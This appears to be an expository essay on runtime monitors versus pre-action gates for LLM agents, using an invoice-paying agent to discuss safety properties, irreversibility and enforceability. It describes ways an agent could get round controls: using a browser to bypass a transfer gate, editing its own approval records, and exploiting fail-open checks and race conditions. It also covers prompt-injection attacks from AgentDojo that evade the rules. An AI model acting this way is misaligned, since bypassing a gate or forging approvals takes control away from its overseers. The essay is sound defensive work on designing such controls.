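# Why detecting a violation cannot replace preventing it when an agent's actions are irreversible

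## Monitors, gates and actions that cannot be taken back

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks a program while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, compares each action with a written requirement and raises an alarm once the requirement has been broken. A related field, runtime enforcement, checks each action before it takes effect and can stop a forbidden one. Both fields were developed for conventional software, partly because proving a large program correct before release often takes too much work. They now also apply to software agents, in which a language model picks the next step and calls tools to carry it out, so a wrong choice can send an email or make a payment. Which method suits an agent depends largely on whether anyone can undo its actions.

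### An office agent and its trace

Picture an agent that handles invoices for a small firm. It has four tools: it can read a file, edit a file, send an email and transfer money. The firm starts with two requirements, no transfer without a manager's approval and at most 1,000 euros a day to any one recipient. (Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with a close relative of this agent, an email and payments assistant with a daily cap per recipient and a rule that nothing goes out once the user has revoked access.) One morning the following happens:

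1. The agent reads two invoices from a printing company, Harbour Print.
2. A manager approves two transfers to Harbour Print, of 700 and 400 euros.
3. The agent transfers 700 euros to Harbour Print.
4. The agent edits the ledger to record the payment.
5. The agent transfers 400 euros to Harbour Print.
6. The agent emails Harbour Print a payment confirmation.

This sequence is the trace of the run. The manager takes step 2, but the trace includes it because one of the requirements mentions approvals. A prefix is any part of the trace that starts at step 1: step 1 alone, steps 1 to 2, and so on up to all six.

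After four steps Harbour Print has received 700 euros, which is within the daily cap of 1,000 euros per recipient. The fifth step brings the total to 1,100, and whatever the agent does afterwards, the run will contain a day on which the cap was exceeded. A prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement is called a bad prefix. The first one here ends at step 5, and the full six-step trace is also bad because it begins with those five steps. The 400-euro transfer is well under the cap by itself and has a manager's approval. It is a violation only because of the 700 euros sent two steps earlier, which is why the theory works with prefixes rather than single actions.

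Suppose Harbour Print sends 100 euros back that afternoon. The prefix stays bad, because the firm limited what the agent transfers in a day and the agent has transferred 1,100. If the firm had instead limited the net amount paid to a recipient as of midnight, the refund would have brought the run within the limit, and no prefix could turn bad before midnight. The wording of a requirement therefore determines when a run can no longer satisfy it. Whether any continuation can satisfy a requirement depends on the requirement and the trace, and is easily confused with the separate question of whether the firm can get its money back.

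### What a run can break, and what a monitor can settle

The cap and the approval rule are both safety properties. The idea goes back to Leslie Lamport in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put it into the form that Ray still uses. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, the ones that comply, and pad out a run that stops by repeating its last state for ever. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside it has a bad prefix:

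$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. For the cap, $\sigma$ can be any run that starts with the six steps above, and $i$ is 5.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of a run, or prefix, has at least one continuation that complies, so no prefix can violate the property. "Harbour Print eventually gets a payment confirmation" is a liveness property because, even after a thousand steps without the email, the next step could still be the email. Many everyday requirements mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay only approved invoices, and do pay them" combines the safety property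 of paying only approved invoices, which a prefix can violate, with the liveness property of eventually paying them.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor that gives one of three verdicts after each step: violated if no continuation can comply, satisfied if every continuation must comply, and undecided otherwise. The first two verdicts are final because further steps only narrow the set of possible continuations. The following verdicts are for the firm's two requirements, the confirmation email, and a further requirement that every approved transfer eventually goes through.

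| After step | No transfer without approval | At most 1,000 euros a day to one recipient | A confirmation email eventually goes out | Every approved transfer eventually goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | undecided | violated | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | undecided | violated | satisfied | undecided |

The first column reads "undecided" even though both transfers had approval, because the seventh step could be a transfer without it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) points out that finite observation can show that a run has broken a safety property but cannot, in general, show that it has satisfied one. A monitor for such a requirement therefore outputs "undecided" throughout a run that never violates it.

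The last column is undecided because no prefix of any length can settle the requirement. After step 5 the agent has made both approved transfers, but it may never make one that is approved tomorrow. And while an approved transfer is outstanding, the agent may still make it. Bollig uses the usual term, "ugly", for a prefix that no extension can bring to a final verdict. For this requirement every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. For the cap, the prefix that ends at step 3 is undecided but not ugly, because step 5 settles the verdict. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) also makes the point that some prefixes are neither good, bad nor ugly.

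*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the classical definition, under which a requirement is monitorable when it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that after any prefix some continuation would still produce a final verdict. The first three columns of the table meet this definition and the fourth does not.

Monitorability is a weaker guarantee than the word suggests. Suppose a single requirement combines two of the columns by forbidding transfers without approval and requiring that a confirmation email eventually go out. This requirement is monitorable because an unapproved transfer at any moment would let the monitor report a violation. But if every transfer has approval and the email never goes out, the run violates the requirement and the monitor outputs "undecided" forever. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) criticizes the usual definition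 for this reason and adopts a stricter one, which guarantees the detection of either all bad runs or all good ones. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Aceto and colleagues trace the usual one to Pnueli and Zaks and find that it is read in two ways. Under the first reading, a verdict must be possible after every prefix, and under the second, only after some prefix. "Monitorable" has the first, more common meaning here.

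The firm can make a requirement like the one in the last column monitorable by adding a deadline or by letting the monitor observe that the run is over. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, illustrates the first method with the availability of a computing resource: "nobody waits for ever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than so many seconds" is. Similarly, a run that violates "every approved transfer goes through within two working days" has a bad prefix that ends when the second day runs out. For the second method, Aceto and colleagues note that every property of finite traces becomes monitorable once the end of the trace is visible, so if an office agent's session closes at six, the monitor can give its final verdict then.

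### A monitor beside a gate

Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes verification monitors from enforcers. A verification monitor analyses the events it receives and flags violations, but doesn't change the system's behaviour. An enforcer acts as a proxy between the system and its environment, so it can suppress or insert actions. Cassar places runtime adaptation between the two, because it lets the violation happen and then reacts. For the office agent, that might mean freezing the transfer tool for the rest of the day once the total has reached 1,100 euros, which would prevent a third payment but not undo the second.

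A gate is an enforcer that takes a decision on each action the agent proposes. In Ray's definition it has three inputs: the history of effects so far, the proposed action, and the scores of any judges. A judge is a fallible classifier for questions that arithmetic can't answer, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another, and it does this before the action commits, that is, before it becomes an effect in the world. (Ray also proves which requirements such a gate can enforce.)

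At step 5, the monitor receives a payment log entry showing that 400 euros have gone to Harbour Print. It adds 400 to 700 and outputs "violated". The gate instead receives a request to send the 400 euros, does the same sum and refuses. Because the refused attempt had no effect, the trace of effects still has only four steps, and spending is still within the cap. The refusal could still affect what the agent does later. For example, the agent might email Harbour Print to confirm a payment it never sent. Ray deliberately leaves such effects out of the basic model and treats them separately.

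Both devices can use quite simple mechanisms. Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. He writes the rule as an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". A read moves the automaton from the first state to the second, which has no transition for a send. The office agent would enter the second state at step 1, so there would be no transition for the email at step 6. Schneider envisions a mechanism that terminates a program when it is about to take a step for which the automaton has no transition.

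A monitor can also wait for the bank's reply, or for the end of the session, before giving a verdict on the run, whereas a gate must allow or block an action using only what is known before it takes effect. Both depend on the events that reach them, and Bollig stresses that a monitor typically observes only part of what a system does. If the manager approves transfers by telephone and nobody logs the call, neither a monitor nor a gate can tell an approved transfer from an unapproved one.

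### When an action counts as irreversible

Whether an action is irreversible depends just as much on who wants to undo it, and with what means, as on the action itself. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agents' tools by how recoverable their effects are, and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone or something must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that wants to restore it must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

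Step 4, the edit to the ledger, can meet all three conditions if the firm keeps old versions of its files, though restoring yesterday's version also erases whatever the bookkeeper has entered since. The transfer at step 5 fails the second condition once the money reaches Harbour Print's account, because only Harbour Print can send it back. The email at step 6 fails the third because the recipient still has the message, even if the firm has a perfect copy of its mailbox from before the message was sent.

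When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, it may still be possible to compensate with a new action that makes up for the effect. If Harbour Print refunded the 400 euros, for example, the firm would have its money back, but its bank statement would show two entries where there had been none. How much compensation is enough is a matter of judgement, and the literature doesn't agree even on an ordinary email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put content intended for outsiders in their least recoverable class, even when someone can delete the stored message. A correction seems to be enough for a wrong invoice number, but it plainly isn't enough for a salary list that went to the wrong address.

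Whether an action is reversible also depends on time. Suppose the bank lets the firm's finance clerk recall a transfer until four in the afternoon, and the agent has no recall tool. The clerk can reverse the payment of step 5 until four, but the agent can't reverse it at all. The period in which someone can still undo or make good an effect is its undo window, which for the clerk ends at four. An action is irreversible for a given operator, means of recovery and time limit if the operator cannot use those means within that limit to restore the earlier state or acceptably make good the effect.

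The operator can nearly always restore the agent itself. Zhai and colleagues divide the state of a run into two layers. The first is the agent's context, which holds its instructions, its reasoning so far and the results its tools have returned. Because all of this is data, the operator can reset it by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, where only some actions can be undone.

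*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents, developed at Amazon, that can rewind an agent to an earlier turn. Rewinding removes the later part of the conversation from the model's view and uses an undo journal to restore files the agent changed. It does not take back anything that has already left the machine, such as a web request.

Rewinding the office agent to the end of step 2 restores a context that shows two approved transfers and no payments, but the bank's records still show 1,100 euros gone. If the agent continues from there, it pays Harbour Print a second time. A crash can cause a similar mismatch without a rewind. Eisenach and colleagues note that producing an effect and recording its result are separate operations, so a failure between them can leave a call that someone has to reconcile afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi point to a tool called ACRFence,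 which records irreversible effects to constrain what an agent may retry after a restore.

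## When a verdict comes too late, and when the same check can prevent

By the time the monitor outputs "violated" at step 5, Harbour Print already has the extra 400 euros. The argument against relying on a monitor in such cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A monitor that watches completed effects reports a violation only once a bad prefix exists.
2. By then, the last action of that prefix has taken effect.
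3. If that effect is irreversible, nothing the firm does afterwards restores compliance.
4. So the decision must fall between the attempt and the effect, that is, after the agent proposes the action and before the action changes anything.

The verdict can't come sooner, because a monitor that output "violated" while the run could still comply would be wrong if the run went on to comply. The monitor could still warn of a possible violation. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, mentions ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behavior and intervenes when it predicts a risk. But predictions can be wrong, and acting on them will sometimes stop a run that would have complied. In practice, the report of a violation may come even later. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from public GitHub issues in which agents overran a spending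 budget. A retry loop can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices, and Khan points out that budget alerts fire only after the agent has paid for the call.

The last action has already taken effect by the time of the verdict only because this monitor observes completed effects. Ferrando treats an attempt and its effect as two separate observations. A monitor that observed attempts would receive the 400-euro request before the bank did, and the main objection to the argument starts from this possibility.

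The claim about restoring compliance needs correcting. If the requirement is a safety property, nothing restores compliance even when the effect is fully reversible, because no later action can remove the violation from the run. Suppose the agent edits a ledger it was forbidden to touch, and a minute later the bookkeeper puts the old version back. The run still contains a forbidden edit, but the firm has its ledger again and may not care. If the agent instead sends a salary list to the wrong address, the firm has no such remedy. So the premise should be that nothing the firm does afterwards can restore what the requirement was meant to protect.

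The argument is strongest when the irreversible action is the one that completes the bad prefix. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from cancelling an invoice in the ledger once the firm has paid it. The payment is irreversible but complies with the rule. If the agent then cancels the invoice, it completes the bad prefix, but the bookkeeper can reverse the cancellation. A late verdict therefore does little harm, even though the run contains an irreversible action.

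The premises only establish the latest moment for the decision. Deciding before the agent has proposed anything would work just as well. For instance, the firm could leave out the transfer tool. Schneider notes that a program needs no run-time check if someone can prove beforehand that it never violates the requirement. He cites proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that a machine checks before running it. Such a proof is harder to produce when a language model picks the next step. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with such agents are mostly rules applied to individual tool calls.

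### Running the monitor one step earlier

The strongest objection is that the argument is about where the monitor sits, and the firm can move it. At step 5 the monitor and the gate computed the same sum, and one automaton can serve as both. It computes the state that a proposed transfer would put it in. If that state is "violated", the firm refuses the transfer and the automaton stays in its current state. Otherwise the transfer goes ahead and the automaton enters the new state.

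Ray proves that this construction is enough for a safety property, provided the automaton can tell good prefixes from bad ones. The gate simulates the automaton and refuses exactly those steps that would turn a good prefix bad. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a working system of this kind, which checks whether adding a proposed tool call to the trace so far would keep the agent compliant. If an agent tries to use a tool without first calling the required authentication tool, Agent-C detects this before the call runs and sends the model feedback so that it can propose something else.

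The rule "no transfer without a manager's approval" shows the two uses side by side. Let each approval name a recipient and an amount and cover one transfer. The automaton keeps a list of unused approvals. An approval adds an entry, a matching transfer removes it, and a transfer with no matching entry leads to a "violated" state that the automaton never leaves. Suppose the agent pays a courier company, mistakenly tries to pay the same bill twice, and later pays another bill:

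| Event | Monitor on completed effects | Total paid | Same automaton as a gate | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves 300 euros | one approval unused | 0 | one approval unused | 0 |
| Agent requests a transfer of 300 | none unused | 300 | allows it; none unused | 300 |
| Agent requests the same 300 again | violated | 600 | refuses it; none unused | 300 |
| Manager approves 250 euros | violated | 600 | one approval unused | 300 |
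| Agent requests a transfer of 250 | violated | 850 | allows it; none unused | 550 |

The table assumes that the refusal doesn't change what the agent does next. The transition rules are identical in both columns. The approval rule is easy to move because it depends only on the past, so the information needed to check it is available when the agent makes the request. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that existing monitors, such as MonPoly and DejaVu, can decide rules of exactly this form, where an irreversible action on any object requires prior approval for that object.

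The firm does have to distinguish requests the agent attempts from those that take effect. If it feeds every request to the monitor and blocks whenever the monitor outputs "violated", the duplicate request puts the automaton into its violated state permanently, and the firm also blocks the 250 euros that the manager approved. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and notes that it isn't evidence that the later requests are unsafe. Resetting the automaton after each refusal can be worse, because it erases history that the check still needs. For the daily cap, a reset would return the running total to zero and let the agent spend another 1,000 euros.

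Ferrando also tried the conversion with an existing monitoring library, Reelay. In the test workflow, a program could repair a faulty system only if it had approval from within the last six monitor steps and a saved checkpoint from within the last three. It could also send out reports, subject to rules about their content and destination. Seven scripted runs contained 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six went ahead. With Reelay as the gate, two still went ahead, because whether they were unsafe depended on the text or destination of a report, which Reelay did not receive. When Ferrando added a second monitor that checked the reports, the two monitors together blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. A script rather than a language model chose the actions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real agent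 would trigger it.

### What a mechanism that can only stop a program can enforce

Schneider proved that a mechanism that can only watch a program and terminate it can enforce only safety properties. People sometimes cite this theorem to argue that prevention is a weaker tool than detection.

First, the mechanism monitors one run, so the requirement must be one that a single run can satisfy or violate by itself. This excludes a rule that no information may flow from one variable to another, because whether the two variables' values are related depends on what they would have been in other runs.

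Second, the mechanism can't base its decision on what the program will do next, and the program may stop at any moment, so any prefix it allows could turn out to be the whole run. It must therefore block any prefix that would be unacceptable as a complete run, even if the program would have corrected the problem one step later. Blocking a prefix also rules out every longer run that begins with it.

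Third, if the mechanism rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions mean that every rejected run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

Ray reaches the same boundary for a gate that refuses an action and lets the agent continue. The proof relies on what Cassar and others call transparency, which means that an enforcer should not alter a compliant run. Suppose a run violates the requirement but has no bad prefix. Then each of its prefixes is also the beginning of some compliant run. A transparent gate must allow every step, because the agent could still be on a compliant run, so it allows the whole violating run. Deciding at random doesn't help, and neither does letting the gate substitute one action for another.

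The requirements whose every violation a monitor can detect after finitely many steps are also safety properties, so this result doesn't separate detection from prevention in the way the claim suggests. For a requirement outside that class, neither a monitor nor an enforcement mechanism is enough. The theorem holds in only one direction, since some safety properties have no such enforcement mechanism. Schneider's example is a deadline, because nothing can stop time from passing.

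Mechanisms that run together enforce all of their requirements, so the firm can keep one automaton for the cap and another for approvals, and refuse a transfer if either would enter its violated state. A mechanism that enforces a stricter requirement also enforces the original one, but it may refuse some runs that comply with the original or, in the extreme case, refuse every run.

### Ferrando's conditions, and how each one fails

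Ferrando states conditions under which a gate is guaranteed to prevent violations. Let $L$ be the set of finite sequences of effects that have not broken the requirement. The empty sequence is in $L$, and so is every beginning of a sequence in $L$. Write $u$ for the effects so far and $x$ for the effect the agent proposes. The conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks $x$ against the actual $u$.
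3. The check is mandatory and synchronous, which means that the action waits for the verdict, and it rejects every $x$ for which $ux$ is not in $L$.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, blocks the action.

If these hold, every sequence of completed effects is in $L$. The proof is by induction. At the start $u$ is empty, so it is in $L$. If the gate blocks $x$, $u$ doesn't change. If $x$ takes effect, it must have passed through the gate, which checked it against the actual $u$. If $ux$ were outside $L$, the gate would have rejected $x$, and the rejection would have prevented it from taking effect. So $ux$ is in $L$.

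The proof fails if the agent can bypass the gate. If the agent has a browser tool, it can log in to the website of the firm's bank and fill in the transfer form there, and the gate around the transfer tool receives no request. Schneider makes this point about his rule against sending messages after reading a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and the rule works only if its author has found them all.

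A check can also start on time but finish too late. To save time, the firm might let a transfer begin while a slow check is still running. If the check outputs "violated" a second after the bank has accepted the payment, it can only detect the violation, as an ordinary monitor would.

A check can also run in time but lack the information it needs to decide correctly. In a further experiment by Ferrando, a program could send out a report about an incident only if it had approval for that same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's input, a report about incident B went through on the approval for incident A. When the gate received events from the reporting tool but not from the approval tool, it blocked both legitimate reports.

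The last condition concerns what happens when the check itself fails. If the database of approvals times out and the connection to the bank is set to proceed without a response, the money goes out unchecked. This setting is called fail-open. The alternative, fail-closed, stops every payment until the database recovers, including those the manager has approved.

All of this holds only if the gate's records are correct. Schneider requires the mechanism to be isolated from the program it controls, so that the program can't write to the automaton's state. The office agent can edit files, so if managers keep their approvals in a spreadsheet it can open, it can approve its own transfers.

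### Races between check and effect

The condition that checks and effects happen one at a time is easy to break by accident. Suppose the agent sends Harbour Print the 700 and the 400 euros in parallel. The check for the first transfer reads a total of zero and passes. The check for the second transfer runs before the total has been updated, so it also reads zero and passes. The firm has paid 1,100 euros, although each check calculated correctly.

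Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 cost units. Each checked that the budget could cover an estimated 31 units, then made a language model call that cost 23. Without a lock, all three checks passed before any sub-agent had recorded its spending, and the sub-agents spent a total of 69 units in each of 30 trials. Khan then added a lock that let only one sub-agent at a time reserve its 31 units before the call. Each returned the surplus afterwards, and the total stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. As Khan acknowledges, the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race causes overspending but not how often. The same pattern appears in 11 entries of Khan's catalogue.

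The fix blocked a call that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 46 units in total, which was within the budget, but two reservations of 31 units each did not fit, so only one sub-agent made its call. This illustrates the stricter requirement from Schneider's corollary. The firm can avoid the problem with bank transfers because it knows the amount in advance and can reserve exactly that. But the cost of a call to a language model is known only after the reply, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times what the calls end up costing.

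*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the reservation rule in general form. If $b$ is the amount already reserved and $B$ is the budget, the agent may issue a new instruction with spending limit $q$ only when

$$b + q \le B.$$

Because the reservation comes before the instruction, total spending can't exceed $B$ as long as the provider never charges more than an instruction's limit. Whether that condition holds depends on the provider. If the provider may exceed a limit by some tolerance, the reservation has to include the tolerance.

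A lock works only for records that the gate controls, but an agent also checks information that other people control. The agent might read a supplier's account number on a web page and make the payment a minute later, after someone has changed the page. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first dedicated study of such flaws in agents based on language models. It combined rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools, which reduced the share of runs with a flaw from 12% to 8%.

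That leaves two thirds of the flaws in place. *Mind the Gap* rewrites prompts to steer the agent towards acting in a single step, or checking the state again immediately before it acts. This is sensible advice, but the model may not follow it, and even a last-second check leaves a short gap in which the state can change. To close that gap, whoever owns the state has to do the check as part of the action. A bank, for example, could refuse a transfer when the name and account number don't match.

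### Refusing must itself be safe

In Ferrando's proof, a refusal leaves $u$ unchanged, and $u$ was acceptable before, so the gate can always fall back on doing nothing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this an explicit condition. It proves that a mechanism that can only halt a system can enforce a requirement exactly when a run in which nothing happens complies, some procedure can decide whether a given prefix can still be part of a compliant run, and every violation goes back to an action that the mechanism can stop.

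Ray's basic model has the same fallback built in, because the verdict on a run depends only on the run's external effects, and a refused action has none.

Outside the model, a refusal can do damage by leaving a job half done. Suppose the agent pays forty employees one at a time, under a limit on total spending that leaves room for only thirty. The gate enforces the limit by refusing the last ten transfers, but ten people then have no wages, and the firm can't easily take back the other thirty payments. If the firm also requires that either everyone or no one has been paid by noon, the gate could have refused safely only before the first transfer, by treating the payroll as a single action and checking the whole sum.

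### What survives of the argument

When an action's irreversible effect would complete a bad prefix, a check has to finish before the effect, while the action can still be blocked. The argument doesn't show that this check needs different logic from the monitor's. For the approval rule and the daily cap, the same automaton can handle both monitoring and prevention. The extra work is routing every transfer through it, reserving amounts and choosing what happens when it fails. The delay can be short. In Ferrando's benchmarks, the first monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call, not counting the monitor's own computation.

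Whether the firm can move its check therefore depends on how the agent connects to each tool. The tool must wait for the monitor's verdict, even if the monitor receives the request first. Ferrando's software can pass a request to the monitor in advance and still be configured only to observe. The monitor would then receive the request for the 400-euro transfer before the bank did, but the transfer could go through before the verdict.

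## Sort the requirements: which can be detected but not prevented

The approval rule and the daily cap are easy to check before a transfer because they depend only on past actions and on what the request contains. Many requirements are different. A firm can state such a requirement clearly, and a monitor can report every violation, yet there is no moment at which a gate could have refused one. Five questions help to find these requirements:

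1. Can the gate refuse the event that completes the violation, or does the clock or another person complete it?
2. Does the request contain everything the verdict depends on, or does part of it arrive only with the result?
3. Does the harmful request differ from a legitimate one, or do only later steps reveal its purpose?
4. Can a program decide the condition exactly, or does it take judgement?
5. Does every route to the effect pass through the gate, or do some routes only leave an entry in a log?

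A gate can enforce a requirement if the first alternative holds every time and a finite run can break the requirement. Each time the second alternative holds instead, there is a gap between detection and prevention, and one requirement can have several such gaps.

### Deadlines and other people

Suppose a firm requires that an agent's access to the bank account end within 60 seconds after a manager withdraws it. This is a safety property, because if the access lasts longer than that, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A monitor with a clock can report the violation as soon as the 60 seconds are over. But a gate that only refuses actions the agent proposes can't prevent the violation, because it can happen even if the agent proposes nothing.

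Basin and colleagues build this difference into their theory of enforcement by dividing actions into controllable ones, which a mechanism can stop, and merely observable ones, which it can only record. The passing of time is merely observable. If an event of this kind completes a violation, the mechanism can enforce the requirement only by stopping a controllable action earlier in the run. For the 60-second rule, the only candidate is the manager's own order to withdraw access, and a gate that blocked that order would comply with the rule in an absurd way.

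Someone other than the agent can also cause a violation. If the account must never fall below 500 euros, a gate can refuse the agent's transfers, but the electricity company's direct debit may still take the balance from 600 to 450. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that separates what the agent controls from what its environment controls. The agent decides which tools it calls, with what arguments and how often, while the environment determines the tool results, the user's input, the permissions and the actions of other agents. Each rule consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet as long as the assumption holds. If the assumption fails permanently, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment, not the agent.

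The firm can often find a preventable rule close to the one it wanted. For example, the gate can enforce "The agent makes no use of the account after the manager's order" because it only has to remember that the order was given and refuse every later request. This stops the agent, but not someone who has copied the access key. The firm could instead use a mechanism that withdraws the access itself. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* studies monitors that can insert their own actions, and points out that a monitor may lack the secret key that an action requires.

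### Facts that arrive with the result

A firm forbids its agent to read medical data, and the agent requests customer record 4117, which includes a doctor's note. The request contains only the record number, so nobody could tell from it alone that reading the record would break the rule.

ContrAgent checks conditions on a call before the tool runs, and conditions on the result before the agent receives it. It can withhold the result, but as Xiao and colleagues note, this does not undo what the tool did to produce it. Whether withholding counts as prevention depends on what the firm wants to protect. Withholding is enough if the aim is to keep medical data out of the language model's context, but if the firm must account for every opening of a medical file, the violation has already happened by the time the tool returns a result.

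When an action changes something, withholding its result can make matters worse. Suppose the firm forbids transfer fees above 10 euros, and the bank states its fee only in the reply. Withholding a reply that mentions a 45-euro fee doesn't recover the money. It also leaves the agent without evidence that the payment went through, so the agent may send it again.

The firm could get the deciding fact earlier, for example by labelling its medical records in advance or asking the bank for a binding quote before each transfer. Until then, a gate can only apply a stricter rule, such as refusing every unlabelled record, which will block many harmless ones.

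### Steps whose purpose shows later

Suppose the agent is allowed to order equipment only for the firm's own use. On Monday it orders twenty laptops, which an office might well need. On Thursday it lists eighteen of them for sale on an auction site.

A monitor can report the problem on Thursday, when the agent lists the goods it ordered for auction. A gate can block that listing, so it can enforce a ban on reselling what the agent has ordered. But the firm wanted to protect its money, which the agent had already spent on Monday. Monday's request and the history before it were identical to those in an honest run, so a gate that decides from these alone must allow both orders or refuse both.

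Xiao and colleagues found a related problem when they replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs. Their rules blocked an action with side effects if its target came from a tool output and was not one of the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. Just under a fifth of the remaining successful attacks used only legitimate values, so the rules could not catch them.

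If the first step can wait, the firm can hold it until someone confirms the purpose. Otherwise, the firm has to choose between refusing some honest orders and discovering some dishonest ones late.

### Conditions that take judgement

Ray's assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient exactly, but it needs a classifier to judge whether the text contains personal data. The requirement is still a safety property, and a gate with a perfect classifier would enforce it. Because real classifiers make mistakes, the gate will miss some forbidden emails and block some harmless ones, so its value depends on both error rates.

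Detection has the same weakness. A monitor that runs the same classifier on the same text a minute later makes the same mistakes. A later check is better only if it has more information, such as a recipient's complaint, the rest of the correspondence, or the judgment of a colleague who has ten minutes to read the email. Ray proves that extra information never worsens the best attainable trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, although it doesn't always improve that trade-off. So the firm may well discover on Tuesday morning that an email sent on Monday was a violation, even though no gate could reliably have stopped it.

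It could instead adopt a rule that a program can decide, such as that no file from the personnel folder goes to an outside address. A gate can enforce this exactly, but it also blocks the list of public holidays that someone saved in that folder and misses a salary typed into the body of an email.

### Effects that leave only a log entry

Suppose the agent runs scripts on a rented server, and the firm forbids uploading customer files to outside storage. The hosting company logs every outgoing connection and delivers the log once an hour. If the agent starts a script called "monthly report" that uploads customer files, the gate receives only the request to run the script, with no information about the upload. A monitor that reads the log can report the upload, but up to an hour after it happens.

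This gap comes from how the system is installed, not from the requirement. If the firm puts a firewall in front of the server that refuses connections to unknown addresses, the upload becomes a controllable action. The firm should therefore recheck which violations it can prevent and which it can only detect whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

The agent's replies can be a route of this kind. Xiao and colleagues found that 82% of the AgentDojo attacks they missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its answer. A gate on tool calls never receives that answer, though a transcript would contain it.

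### Exactly which policies a gate can enforce

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Ray gives an exact characterisation. The gate in the theorem has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for data such as account numbers, and counters that it keeps separately for each recipient or other key. For each request it also receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. To enforce a policy, it must let no violation through and leave every compliant run unchanged. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy that at least one run satisfies if and only if

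- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's states, registers and counters, together with the supplied answers, are enough to recognise its good prefixes, the ones that some continuation could still make compliant.

The need for a safety property follows from the argument about compliant runs already described. The second condition can be proved by giving a finite trace, one step at a time, to any gate that enforces the policy. The gate allows every step of a good prefix, because some compliant run begins that way, and refuses the first step that would make the prefix bad. Its refusals therefore separate good prefixes from bad ones, so its memory must be sufficient to tell them apart. A gate that stored only the last ten calls could not enforce the daily cap, since an earlier call might have been a transfer. For a gate that can run any program, the condition is that some procedure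 can decide whether a prefix is good.

The 60-second rule is a safety property, but the theorem does not show that a gate can enforce it, because the runs in Ray's model consist only of actions that someone proposes to the gate. Time appears as a label on an action, such as the date that a trusted clock attaches to a transfer, so the model cannot represent a deadline that passes without any proposed action. The theorem also assumes that the deciding facts are available before the action runs, that the answers about them are correct, and that the effects go through the gate. Much of the sorting procedure checks whether these assumptions hold.

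The restriction to safety properties follows Schneider, and the proof about memory is only a few lines long, so little of this depends on an untested new theory. Ray presents the theorem as a formal result and does not claim to have tested it in the experiments.

### Payments and their confirmations

Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, and one confirmation covers all the payments before it. No prefix of a run can show whether the agent satisfies or violates this requirement, so a running monitor outputs "undecided" however long it waits. The same is true of the rule that every approved transfer eventually goes through.

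A gate can't enforce the requirement either. Ray's proof compares a run in which the agent pays and then confirms with one in which it pays and never confirms. The first run complies, so the gate must allow the payment. The second is identical up to the payment, so the gate must allow it there too, and by the time anyone notices the missing confirmation, the money is gone. Replacing the payment with a different action would alter the compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would still leave the second run without a confirmation.

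Ligatti and colleagues describe a more powerful device, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later. When the agent requests the payment, the automaton queues it and lets the agent continue as if the payment had gone through. When the agent sends the confirmation, the automaton releases the payment and then the confirmation. If the agent never confirms, the payment never reaches the bank. Every compliant run therefore still completes in full, but with a delay.

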